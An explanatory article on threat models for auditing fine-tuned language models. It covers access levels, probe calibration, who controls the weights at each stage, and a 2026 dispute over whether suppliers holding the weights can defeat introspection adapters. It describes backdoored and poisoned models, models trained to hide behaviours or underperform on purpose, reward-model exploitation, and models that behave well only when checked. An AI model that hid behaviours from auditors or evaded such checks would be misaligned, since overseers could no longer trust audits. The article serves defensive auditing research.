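# Threat models in AI auditing: who the adversary is, who controls the model, and why audit tools often do not say

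## What is a threat model, and what does it mean to audit a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means further training an existing AI model on a smaller set of data to suit it to a particular job. *WaXup* (2026), a paper on inspecting fine-tuned models, describes how companies and open-source developers build hundreds of specialised versions of existing models because training a large model from scratch costs too much to do often. Whoever relies on one of these versions may not have chosen everything that went into it. A hospital may run a model that an outside firm tuned, and a model provider may train and host a version using a customer's data.

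To audit a fine-tuned model is to investigate whether it has a behaviour or property that the person relying on it would object to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines an audit more strictly, as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. The auditor of a fine-tuned model may have no such standard to check it against, only a suspicion. The usual suspicion, described in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026), is that an attacker has introduced a harmful specialisation into the model without the deployer's knowledge. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that training on innocent data can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally.

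Someone who plants a behaviour in a model may also try to hide it from the auditor, which doesn't happen when a behaviour arises by accident. A threat model is a statement of who the adversary is, what it wants, what it knows, what it can change and when, and what the defender trusts. The adversary here is the party that the auditor assumes wants the audit to give a wrong answer.

### What a fine-tune is made of

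A language model is a very long list of numbers together with a program that calculates with them. The numbers are the weights. Training adjusts them over and over against examples, and once training stops they determine what the model computes from any input. A checkpoint is one saved copy of the weights. The model that a developer starts from is the base model, and the model that comes out of the further training is the fine-tune. (The terms are relative: one developer's base model may be another developer's fine-tune.)

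Many fine-tunes are LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that the developer trains while leaving the base model's weights unchanged. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical small adapter for that block needs only about 131,000. Developers can therefore share a fine-tune as a small file, which does nothing without its base model.

An audit result describes the checkpoint that the auditor examined. If anyone later changes the weights, the result no longer describes the model in use.

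### What the auditor has to work from

Nobody can find a bias by reading a model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, so auditors need other methods. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts these by the access they require. With black-box access, the auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, train the model further, and see the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between question and answer. Some levels of access fall in between, such as seeing how probable the model rated each possible next word. An auditor may also get "outside-the-box" material, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

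An auditor can therefore have every weight of a fine-tuned model and still not know what it was trained to do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

Black-box evidence is faithful to how a system behaves, as the same paper stresses, because the answers come from the actual system. But testers can ask only a small share of the possible questions, so they can easily miss a rare failure. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against attacks on machine learning. An adversary can build such a system on purpose by tying the bad behaviour to a trigger phrase that no tester is likely to type, and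 Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding these backdoors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, also ties confidence to access. Under that proposal, an audit provides "limited" assurance if it rests on API access to several versions and settings of a system, plus a limited amount of non-public information, and "high" assurance requires white-box access.

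White-box access lets an auditor use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether the model is trying to steer the user. In the simplest kind of probe, the auditor takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers *h*, multiplies each by the corresponding fitted number in a second list *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and raises a flag if the total, *w·h + b*, passes a threshold.

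The main work in building a probe is finding *w* and the threshold, which the auditor can only do on models whose behaviour is already known. This is called calibration. It is necessary because activations carry no labels, and training determines which combination of numbers goes with which idea, so the combination may differ in another model. The threshold also requires known models because the auditor has to learn how often the probe fires on a model with nothing wrong with it. Using a probe on an unknown model therefore means assuming that the model's internals resemble those of the calibration models closely enough for *w* to mean the same thing. This is a reasonable guess for two fine-tunes of one base model, as long as nobody has tried to make it false.

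Many audits also rely on a trusted reference, a model that the auditor believes is clean and compares with the suspect model. Egler and colleagues explicitly assume that the model was harmless before the customer's fine-tuning, and they look only for what the fine-tuning added. This makes the audit much easier, because the auditor can give both models the same question and study the difference. But the comparison does not reveal faults that were already present in the reference.

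### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues call the threat model part of the defence, since it specifies the conditions under which the defence should work and exactly what it should guarantee. Their argument comes from the philosophy of science more than from security. Without a threat model, the claim that a defence "is robust" either cannot be refuted, because its author can dismiss any failure as not the intended kind, or is immediately refuted by an attacker with unlimited powers. A stated threat model gives critics a specific claim to test. An attack from outside the stated conditions may be useful research, but under Carlini and colleagues' rules it does not break the defence, because no one claimed the defence would withstand it.

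They divide the adversary into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a fine-tune audit, the adversary usually wants a bad model to pass. A rival who wanted a good model to fail would also be an adversary by the definition above, but would require a different test.

Fine-tune audits differ most in the adversary's capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates control of the training data from control of the model in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A data-side adversary, as security researchers would call it, chooses examples for the model to learn from but never holds the weights, while a weight-side adversary holds the weights before the auditor receives them. Carlini and colleagues studied doctored inputs, such as altered photographs, so they could rule out an attacker who flips bits in the weights or plants a backdoor as beyond the scope of any defence against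 such inputs. An auditor of fine-tunes can't rule out planted backdoors, because the audit is meant to find them.

A threat model should list timing separately, though people often treat it as part of the adversary's capabilities. NIST sorts attacks by whether they happen in training or after deployment. An audit needs finer divisions, because an adversary might act before the auditor calibrates the tool, between calibration and the audit, or after the audit and before use. The same control over the weights has different consequences at each point.

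Goals, capabilities and knowledge describe the attacker. Egler and colleagues describe the defender separately, under the heading "defense model". Their defender has the customer's dataset, the fine-tuned model and the original model, has to reach a verdict before deployment, and must not get in the way of legitimate customers. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between what the adversary may have altered and what the defender treats as sound. A dataset can be fully visible to the auditor and still be untrusted, because the adversary may have altered it.

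### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

An auditor must decide how much to assume the adversary knows. Security has had a standard answer since January 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key, which two correspondents agree on and can change. His reason was practical. Even if no clerk is a traitor, a system that many people hold is at risk in every engagement in which one of them takes part.

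*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else counts as public. It also quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system."

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep some small thing secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that an adversary cannot work it out by querying the system. For an audit, this means assuming that the adversary knows the auditor's tools. A batch of test questions that the auditor draws fresh for each model could serve as the secret key, but a single probe that the auditor fits once and applies to every model for years would be a poor choice. The assumption is realistic, since people who build audit tools tend to publish them. Egler and colleagues released the code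 of their auditing agent, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, released code and models for an add-on that gets fine-tuned models to report what they have learned.

An adaptive adversary knows the audit method and plans around it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against any other kind of adversary "of very limited utility", and they treat a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that proves almost nothing. The field's history supports this view. NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak adversaries, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of attacks on AI systems that predict their surroundings, classes a study as non-adaptive if it tests one fixed attack against one fixed defence, and holds that such a test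 cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

The weaker assumption still has some merit. NIST calls full attacker knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for finding the worst case, and regards attacks by people with little inside knowledge as the most practical. Some people who produce bad fine-tunes are careless or lazy, or don't expect anyone to check. A tool that catches only them still does some good, but it is a mistake to report that success as evidence that the tool would catch the others.

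### A provider and a clinic

Two imagined cases from Merrill and Medley (June 2026) illustrate the difference. They appear in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Medley signed as "zekem".

In the provider case, a company that owns a large language model offers a fine-tuning API, a service through which customers upload data and the company trains a model on it and hosts the result. The adversary is the customer, who supplies the training data. The provider worries that this data will install malicious behaviour, so it audits the new model before letting anyone use it. The provider ran the training on its own machines, still has the original model for comparison, and can read all the data the customer uploaded.

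In the clinic case, a clinic gets a model for patient intake, the questions that patients answer before they see a doctor, from an outside supplier that fine-tuned a well-known model. The supplier also sells drugs, and the clinic fears that the model will nudge patients towards mentioning symptoms that would make them candidates for those drugs. The adversary is the supplier, which is on the weight side, meaning that it trained the model and could change the weights however it liked before handing them over. The clinic has complete white-box access, but all the weights came from the party it suspects. The clinic may be able to download the base model from the original developer and use that as a trusted reference. It probably has no training data, or only what the supplier chose to show.

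The clinic and the provider could run the same tool, with the same calibration, and get the same score.

### Two rates and a missing name

An audit tool's performance is usually summarised by its detection rate, the share of harmful models it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless models it flags. Egler and colleagues, whose experiments are an example of the provider case, tested their agent on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones. They audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The best version of the agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, which means it flagged 90 of the 160 and one of the 100. A provider that lowers the score at which it flags a model will flag more harmful models but also more harmless ones. When Egler and colleagues allowed the same version no false positives,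 its detection rate fell to 6.2%.

Customers with harmless fine-tunes have no reason to fool anyone, so a false positive rate measured on a fair sample of ordinary jobs should hold roughly for the next batch. The detection rate may not hold for a real adversary, because it is an average over bad models that the testers picked, here eight attacks from the published literature. A real adversary may choose the attack on that list that the agent missed most often, or one that is on nobody's list. If the adversary is the clinic's supplier, it can also do things to the model that no API customer could. The 56.2% is a sound measurement, but readers still have to ask, as with any figure of this kind, which adversaries the audit result holds against.

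## Who controls the model at each stage, from base training to use?

The adversaries an audit result holds against depend on who has the model before and after the audit. NIST notes that several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training a generative AI model, deploying it and building applications on it. An auditor can split a fine-tuned model's history into seven stages: training and release of the base model, calibration of the audit tool, choice of the fine-tuning data, the training run, holding and handover of the checkpoint, the audit, and hosting and use. Calibration has no fixed place in this order, but it usually comes early because people build audit tools for a popular base model and then reuse them.

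### Up to the end of training

Whoever trains the base model controls its code and every weight. A later auditor has little to check the model against, but can test how it behaves and confirm that the downloaded file matches the one the publisher released. Even an honest publisher doesn't fully control the training data, because developers collect much of it from the web. NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. As a basic check, it suggests that whoever publishes the data also publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if the content changes). The publisher may also be the adversary. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a base model can seem harmless until someone else fine-tunes it. An auditor who compared the two models would find the harmful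 behavior only in the fine-tuned one, and might wrongly blame whoever fine-tuned it.

The auditor or the tool's developer normally controls calibration, choosing the known models, the test questions and the threshold. The auditor therefore has good records of this stage, but the choices can still be wrong. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the materials that defenders commonly start from, such as harmful questions paired with safe answers. They warn that a defence may fail or backfire if these materials define harm differently from the attacker's actual aim. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) acknowledges a similar dependence in its method for finding the task that a poisoner has targeted. The auditor lists candidate tasks without reference to the suspect model, and the method assumes that the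 poisoned task is on the list.

Whoever chooses the fine-tuning data decides what the model learns to imitate, and this may not be the customer who uploads it. Li and colleagues note that organisations often gather training examples from crowd workers and open-source contributors, so a bad example may come from someone unknown to both the customer and the provider. Even an auditor who reads the whole dataset may not be able to tell whether fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, because harmless examples can weaken them too, as the survey's own experiments confirmed.

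The party that runs the training controls the code, the settings and the order of the examples. NIST treats control of source code, including details such as the random number generator, as a separate capability, and notes that an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor when someone outsources training. Customers of a fine-tuning API don't control the code, though they may control some settings. Egler and colleagues reproduced published attacks through OpenAI's API, using training settings that matched each attack. One attack needed two phases, with one pass over the first dataset and three over the second. A provider that did the training itself has the training logs and can repeat the run, while someone who receives only the finished model has whatever records the trainer chooses to share.

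### After training

Anyone with write access to a checkpoint can change any number in it or replace the whole file. The auditor has the file itself and perhaps the base model to compare it with. If a trustworthy party took a fingerprint of the file when training ended, the auditor can also check for later changes. More people may have changed the model than the auditor expects. Li and colleagues describe how users download LoRA adapters from sharing platforms, where no institution reviews them, and merge them into their own models. An attacker who publishes such an adapter needs no access to anyone else's training run.

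During the audit, the auditor chooses the tests but may not control the machine that runs the model. An auditor who runs the weights on their own hardware knows which model is being tested. If the auditor sends questions to a service, the host decides which model is used and with what settings. Published audit methods also differ in what they give the auditor. The agent that Egler and colleagues built has the training data and both models. In the main setting of *Localize-and-Detect*, the auditor can only query the two models and see the probabilities they assign to the next token, without access to the weights, the training data or a clean fine-tune for comparison.

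Once the model is in use, its host can alter its behavior without changing the weights, for example by rewriting the instructions that precede each conversation or by filtering the answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of deployed models, therefore distinguishes an audit of a checkpoint from an audit of a deployed system. The same checkpoint may behave differently across regions or customer groups. To find out what is running, an auditor can query the system repeatedly and read the host's logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that these logs link the approved version to a particular deployment and its prompts and settings, and record who can modify it or roll it back. Because the host keeps these logs, they are much weaker evidence when the host is the suspect.

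### Five relationships

An auditor may suspect any of five sources of trouble. The first is an accident of training, in which there is no adversary and nobody wants the audit to go wrong. The second is a customer who supplies data, and the third is a supplier who ships weights. The fourth is the developer, a company that has to satisfy a regulator or some other outsider about a model it built. The fifth is the model itself, because training may have left it with a tendency to behave well only when someone is checking, even if nobody intended that.

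The table lists what the suspected party can change at each stage. The accident column has no suspected party, so it lists what can go wrong instead.

| Stage | Accident of training | Customer who supplies data | Supplier who ships weights | Developer under audit | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training and release | Faults that the fine-tune inherits | Nothing | Nothing, if the auditor gets the base model from its publisher | Data, code and weights | Nothing, though the tendency may start here |
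| Calibration | Known models differ from the suspect model | Nothing | Nothing | The known models, if the developer provides them | Its answers, if the auditor calibrates on it |
| Choice of data | Bad examples that nobody noticed | Every example | Every example | Every example | Any examples that it wrote |
| Training run | Safeguards weaken | Some settings | Settings, code and weights | Settings, code and weights | Its answers, where training depends on them |
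| Holding and handover | Someone sends the wrong file | Nothing | Any weight, until handover | Any weight | Nothing, unless it can reach the stored file |
| Audit | The tests miss a rare fault | Nothing | Nothing, if the auditor runs the model | The version, settings and access on offer | Its answers |
| Hosting and use | An update brings a new fault | The instructions it gives the model | Nothing, unless the supplier is also the host | Weights, settings and filters | Its answers |

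A customer loses control of the model before the finished weights exist, a supplier keeps control until handover, and a developer under audit may never give it up. The conditions in the cells matter as much as the entries. For instance, if the clinic's supplier also hosts the model, it can change the last two stages too, which puts the clinic closer to the position of a regulator facing a developer. The columns differ greatly in what an audit can show.

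### Between calibration and audit

Most of the problems arise in two gaps in this sequence, one of which is between calibration and the audit. If the weights change during that gap in a way that affects the tool, its score no longer means what it did at calibration.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, so some mismatch is normal. A provider can train harmless fine-tunes from the same base model with the same code and count how often the tool flags them. It can then plant known faults in other fine-tunes and count how many the tool finds. The clinic can run similar tests, but only with its own training process. It can't repeat whatever the supplier did, so its error rates describe models the clinic made. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the auditor has no clean fine-tune, so it can't do any calibration that needs one.

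The length of the gap matters much less than who could write to the file during it. A supplier with write access can make any change it knows how to make within an hour, while a checkpoint kept for a year in storage that only the auditor can open stays the same.

In the provider case, the customer affects the weights during this gap only through the training data, and only in ways that the provider's training procedure allows. The tool may still handle some of those changes badly, so the provider has reason to test for them. The clinic has to allow for any weights the supplier could have produced, including weights that no training run would reach.

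### Between audit and use

A result can also go out of date after a sound audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly this happens with models that a provider hosts. Each model acted as a venture investor, reading a start-up's pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Facchini tested four models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in September 2025 and came back a year later. By then two of the models had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

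The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. In 2025 it had given founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. In 2026, with identical prompts, the difference was €12,966. The bias remained, but a regulator relying on the 2025 figure would have been wrong about its size. When Facchini repeated the test on five models five weeks later, three showed no change that remained significant after statistical correction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clearly larger preference for elite founders than before, and the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ambiguous.

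Facchini separates two causes. In "version drift", the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example by adding a safety filter. In "product drift", the name comes to refer to a different model, or to none. In a documented example of product drift, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 while keeping the old name available. Version drift is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it gives no dates, so Facchini offers version drift as an interpretation of the GPT-4.1 result. The evidence is also weaker because the 2025 test did not record which model the server reported using.

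The study is about bias in general-purpose models, and nobody in it was trying to deceive an auditor, but it suggests that customers have little control over this gap. Facchini found stated notice periods of zero to six months. In both cases where policy could be compared with practice, the provider gave three months' notice instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

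An auditor can in principle check that a service still runs the approved model. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on services that run coding agents, describes the usual method. The auditor sends the same questions to the service and to the claimed model in a reference configuration, then tests the hypothesis that both sets of answers come from one distribution. If the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the hypothesis is true) is at or below a chosen limit, the auditor concludes that the service is running something else. The method assumes that the deployment never changes, so a host that makes a permitted change to a setting can fail the test while still running the right model. Loosening the test to allow for such changes also makes it easier for a dishonest host to pass.

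The clinic is better placed here, provided it runs the model on its own machines. Facchini's theory explicitly excludes organisations that hold and serve the weights themselves, since nobody else can change the model they are running. The clinic still has to audit the exact file it will run. Li and colleagues describe work in which a harmful behaviour appeared only after the user compressed the weights for local use.

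### The same weights in two places

Suppose the clinic's supplier makes its patient-intake model twice. The first time, it uploads its example conversations to a provider's fine-tuning API, and the provider trains the model. The second time, the supplier trains the same base model itself, with the same data, code, settings and random choices, and ships the result to the clinic. The two files are bit-for-bit identical, so the same audit gives both the same score. Suppose also that the audit tool flags neither model.

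The provider knows that its own training code produced these weights and that nobody altered them afterwards. It also has the data and can look there for whatever the tool missed. The clean result can therefore be wrong only because of something a customer could do with examples and a few settings. The clinic must also consider that the supplier may have adjusted the weights until the tool stopped flagging them. In this story the supplier didn't do this, but the clinic can't tell that from the file.

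As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose that one fine-tune in 20 is harmful and that the tool flags 56.2% of harmful models and 1% of harmless ones, the best rates that Egler and colleagues measured. (Their agent also used the training data, so the figures are only illustrative.) Of 1,000 models in the provider case, about 22 of the 50 harmful ones pass, as do about 940 of the 950 harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, down from 5%. If the clinic's supplier can make a harmful model look just like a harmless one to the tool, the tool flags 1% of each kind. A model that passes still has a 5% chance of being harmful, so the clinic has learned nothing from the audit.

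If the provider confirmed that the clinic's file had the same fingerprint as the one it had trained, the clinic could rely on much of the provider's evidence. Attestation is meant to provide this kind of confirmation. It would not change the score, but it would give the clinic reason to rule out changes that it previously had to allow for.

The provider trusts the weights but not the supplier's conversations, even though it can read them all. If the clinic used the provider's hosted copy instead of its own file, it would gain the provider's assurance about training but lose its own control over what happens after the audit.

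### What the published schemes leave out

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning to give researchers and standards bodies a shared vocabulary. It sorts attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of documents the model processes while running, and the ability to query the model.

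NIST defines model control as the ability to modify a model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". This definition covers both the provider's customer and the clinic's supplier. Grouping them makes sense for some attacks, since either may be able to strip a model of its safeguards. But the customer can change weights only through someone else's training code, while the supplier can edit them directly. An auditor who knows only that the adversary has "model control" doesn't know which kind of access to prepare for.

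NIST also leaves accidental flaws out of scope, and none of the attacker capabilities it lists describes a model that behaves differently under examination. It includes evaluation in its map of how developers build and release models, and it warns that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment. But it doesn't sort attackers by whether they act before or after the evaluation.

The survey by Li and colleagues is closer to what an auditor needs. It sorts attacks and defences by whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning, and distinguishes four kinds of attacker access: to the training data, to the weights, to a platform for publishing adapters, or to a fine-tuning API. The provider's customer and the clinic's supplier therefore fall into separate classes. The survey also covers safety training that wears off without any attacker, which NIST excludes. In its experiments,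 defences from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, which supports treating the phases separately.

However, the after-tuning phase is too broad for an audit. It covers sharing finished adapters, merging them into other models, deploying models, and scanning them for backdoors. A supplier who alters a checkpoint before the clinic scans it and a host who alters it after the scan would both be acting "after tuning", but the scan could detect only the supplier's change. The survey also excludes attacks that work through prompts or retrieved documents alone, so it does not cover a host who changes a model's standing instructions.

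Neither scheme treats calibration, when someone fits the tool, as a separate stage. An auditor can use either scheme to record that an adversary had access to the weights, but has to add whether that access came before or after calibration.

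## What did the dispute over introspection adapters show?

In the spring of 2026, two research teams seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether an audit tool, the introspection adapter, worked, but they had made different assumptions about who could modify the weights. Shenoy and colleagues published the tool in April. It is a LoRA adapter that an auditor attaches to a fine-tuned model so that the model will describe, in plain language, what its fine-tuning taught it to do.

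### How the adapter works

Language models can sometimes describe behaviours they learned in training, but not reliably. Shenoy and colleagues train this ability using models whose learned behaviours they already know. They made hundreds of fine-tunes of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments, each with a behaviour they had chosen. The full collection has 682 planned fine-tunes in eight categories. One brings up tidal pools in any context, another adds errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. A hundred are harmless role-plays, such as a safety-conscious medical expert. For most categories, the team instructed a model to behave in the chosen way and kept the answers in which a second model detected the behaviour as training examples.

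Because the team planted the behaviours, it could write a correct first-person description of each one. It paired every fine-tune with general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and with answers based on that description. It then trained a single adapter on all these fine-tunes together, to minimise this loss:

*L*(*A*) = −E[ log *p*(*y* | *x*) ], with *p* computed by the combined model *M* ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ *A*

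Here *M* is the base model, Δᵢ is the weights that fine-tune *i* adds to it, *A* is the adapter, and ⊕ means attaching one set of weights to another. The question is *x* and the correct description is *y*, so *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the combined model gives exactly that description. The logarithm makes the penalty large when the correct description has a low probability. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability is one half and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. E is the average over all the fine-tunes and questions. Training changes only *A*. Since the questions are much the same for every fine-tune, the adapter can't reduce the loss far unless its effect on the answers depends on Δᵢ.

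After this stage the models still described behaviours they didn't have, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage. They attached the adapter to the models fine-tuned to have the 10% of behaviours they had kept back, collected the answers, and had a language model score each from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then paired answers so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least two points less, and added pairs that set the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They trained the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

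To audit an unknown fine-tune of the same base model, the auditor attaches the finished adapter, asks the questions and reads the answers. The adapter takes a lot of work to build but is easy to reuse. All of its training counts as calibration.

### What the tests measured

The best-known result comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model with one audit tool at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a grading model judged any of the guesses correct. Over 16 runs per model, Shenoy and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the earlier white-box tools. Naming a behaviour is harder than flagging a model, although allowing ten guesses makes it easier. Every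 model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

The test closest to the provider's problem used nine fine-tunes that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise. Shenoy and colleagues built them by following a published attack on fine-tuning APIs, whose training data may look harmless to a reader. This time a language model condensed the answers into a list of five guesses, five times for each fine-tune. The list contained a correct guess in 26 of 45 attempts (57.8%), and the tool caught seven of the nine fine-tunes at least once. The answers mentioned that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but not the cipher. The adapter's training had included nothing of this kind, so the result is good evidence that it can detect some behaviours absent from its training.

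In one list of guesses that counted as a success, the top guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies and discourages people from seeking emergency care. Shenoy and colleagues identify this as a common hallucination of the adapter. The correct guess, that the model carries out requests without questioning them, came second. The grader could compare the list with the right answer, but a provider would have to investigate the guesses one by one.

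The adapter was also worse at revealing motives than symptoms. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and two without it, but never the aim that connected them. Faults already present in the base model were also harder to bring out. For two AuditBench behaviours, the share of correct answers was 22% and 26% when the behaviour was introduced after the adapter's training, and 8% and 10% when it was already in the base model.

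Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate. When they attach the adapter to a model without any of the planted behaviours, it tends to produce descriptions from the adapter's training set, and this is worst on the base model. They add in their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that their usual measure, the share of answers that describe the behaviour correctly, captures only true positives.

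The introspection adapters paper doesn't give an overall false positive rate, but one experiment provides a partial figure. It used two models that the UK AI Security Institute had released after training them to underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other faults. Such claims were therefore only about twice as common in the models that had been trained to underperform. The team had no benign models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama to use as a control, according to an appendix.

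The choice of training models also matters. In an experiment without the DPO stage, including the harmless role-plays reduced the average share of correct answers on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm. If they are right, the adapter trained without the role-plays scored higher partly because it generally tended to report harmful behavior, and that tendency would cause false alarms about a provider's ordinary customers.

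### Which adversary the paper had in view

The paper mentions attackers but has no threat-model section in the main text or appendices. In the introduction, Shenoy and colleagues list "attacker-induced backdoors" among the possible results of fine-tuning, and they present the cipher test as a simulation of a realistic API attack. In their blog summary, they warn that adversaries might introduce training data with backdoors. They also name API attacks as a use for the tool in the abstract for their poster at ICML, a machine learning conference. These mentions suggest an adversary who acts through the training data. But Shenoy and colleagues never say that the adversary has no access to the weights, or whether it knows that the auditor will use an adapter.

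Some of the experiments suggest a wider claim, that the adapter would work on a fine-tune from a hostile supplier. The makers of the AuditBench models and the two British models ran the training themselves and held the weights throughout, as such a supplier would, so a reader could reasonably infer this from the adapter's success on them. However, none of the tests involved an adaptive adversary, because the models came from earlier projects and were not designed to defeat the adapter, and the cipher attack was also older than the tool.

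### How the teams found out

In May, *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* reported that introspection adapters are unreliable when the supplier of a fine-tune holds the weights. The preprint briefly describes its adversary as someone who releases a fine-tune and sends the weights to an auditor, who then attaches the adapter and tries to detect the planted behaviour.

Merrill and Medley asked Keshav Shenoy, the first author of the adapter paper, what he thought. According to Merrill and zekem, Shenoy's team had the provider case in mind, while their own preprint assumed the clinic case. Shenoy's side has not published an account of this conversation, but the published one fits the wording of his paper.

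Each team was right under its own assumption. The provider's customer never holds the weights, so it cannot do what Merrill and Medley's supplier did. The 57.8% still fairly measures the tool's performance against nine attacks of the kind a customer could attempt. But none of Shenoy's experiments included a supplier who prepared the weights with the adapter in mind.

This doesn't make the adapter safe for the provider. A customer who knew about it could choose training data to try to evade it, and neither team tested that.

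It is also unclear whether Merrill and Medley "broke" the tool. Carlini and colleagues' rule about attacks from outside a defence's stated conditions does not settle the question, because Shenoy and colleagues stated no conditions. The April paper could have settled it with one sentence stating that the adversary supplies data and never touches the weights. A clinic reading that sentence would also have known that nobody had tested the tool for its situation.

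### How far the finding reaches

*Symmetry Defeats Auditing* reports experiments on seven fine-tunes of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, with one version of the adapter. All seven come from the collection that Shenoy and colleagues released. Most are odd rather than malicious, though Merrill and Medley use the second word. One replies in the style of amusement-park safety instructions, one writes like a frantic sous-chef, and two, which have the same description, format answers like pages of a manual. Merrill and Medley say they wanted to test the rest of the collection and other audit tools but had limited computing power.

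Before Merrill and Medley intervened, the adapter had a 100% detection rate on all seven fine-tunes. This makes the effect of their intervention easy to see, but the experiment can't show what would happen with fine-tunes that the adapter detects less reliably. Seven cases are also too few to estimate how often a supplier would succeed. But a few clear demonstrations are strong evidence that a supplier could succeed, which is enough reason for the clinic not to rely on a clean result.

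The preprint's wider conclusion is much less secure. Merrill and Medley "theorize" that the same weakness affects any audit tool based on a model's internal states, but they analyzed only one other technique and ran no experiments on it.

Even if it is true, it doesn't cover tools that only question the model and read its answers. The next-best tool on AuditBench must have been one of these, because it scored 53% and the best of the earlier white-box tools scored 44%. An auditor who used it instead of the adapter would have scored six percentage points lower on that benchmark. The difference could be larger or smaller with a real supplier, since a supplier can also train a model to give misleading answers.

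The broader complaint that many auditing tools "do not specify the attacker-defender relationship" comes from the same preprint. Merrill and Medley make it in one sentence and don't list or count the papers they examined. In their June post, Merrill and zekem add that auditing papers rarely specify who controls the weights and when, and they discuss two other techniques as examples. Shenoy's paper supports the complaint because it doesn't state the intended adversary, though a careful reader can infer it. Still, three examples chosen by the people making the argument are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field.

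### What happened afterwards

Shenoy does not seem to have published a reply. He posts on the forum LessWrong as keshavs, and *keshavs's Shortform* lists two pieces of work, neither of which answers Merrill and Medley. One announces the adapters. The other, from October, again concerns an attack through the training data, in which attackers can covertly influence a model by changing which "teacher" model writes just 100, or 0.5%, of the fine-tuning examples.

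Other researchers have since used adapters for different purposes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier studies as aimed mainly at backdoors and poisoned data, which agrees with what Shenoy told Merrill and Medley. Yoshida and colleagues study accidental changes instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each complied with harmful requests more or less often than its base model. They then trained adapters to describe the change in each of several categories, such as fraud or violence.

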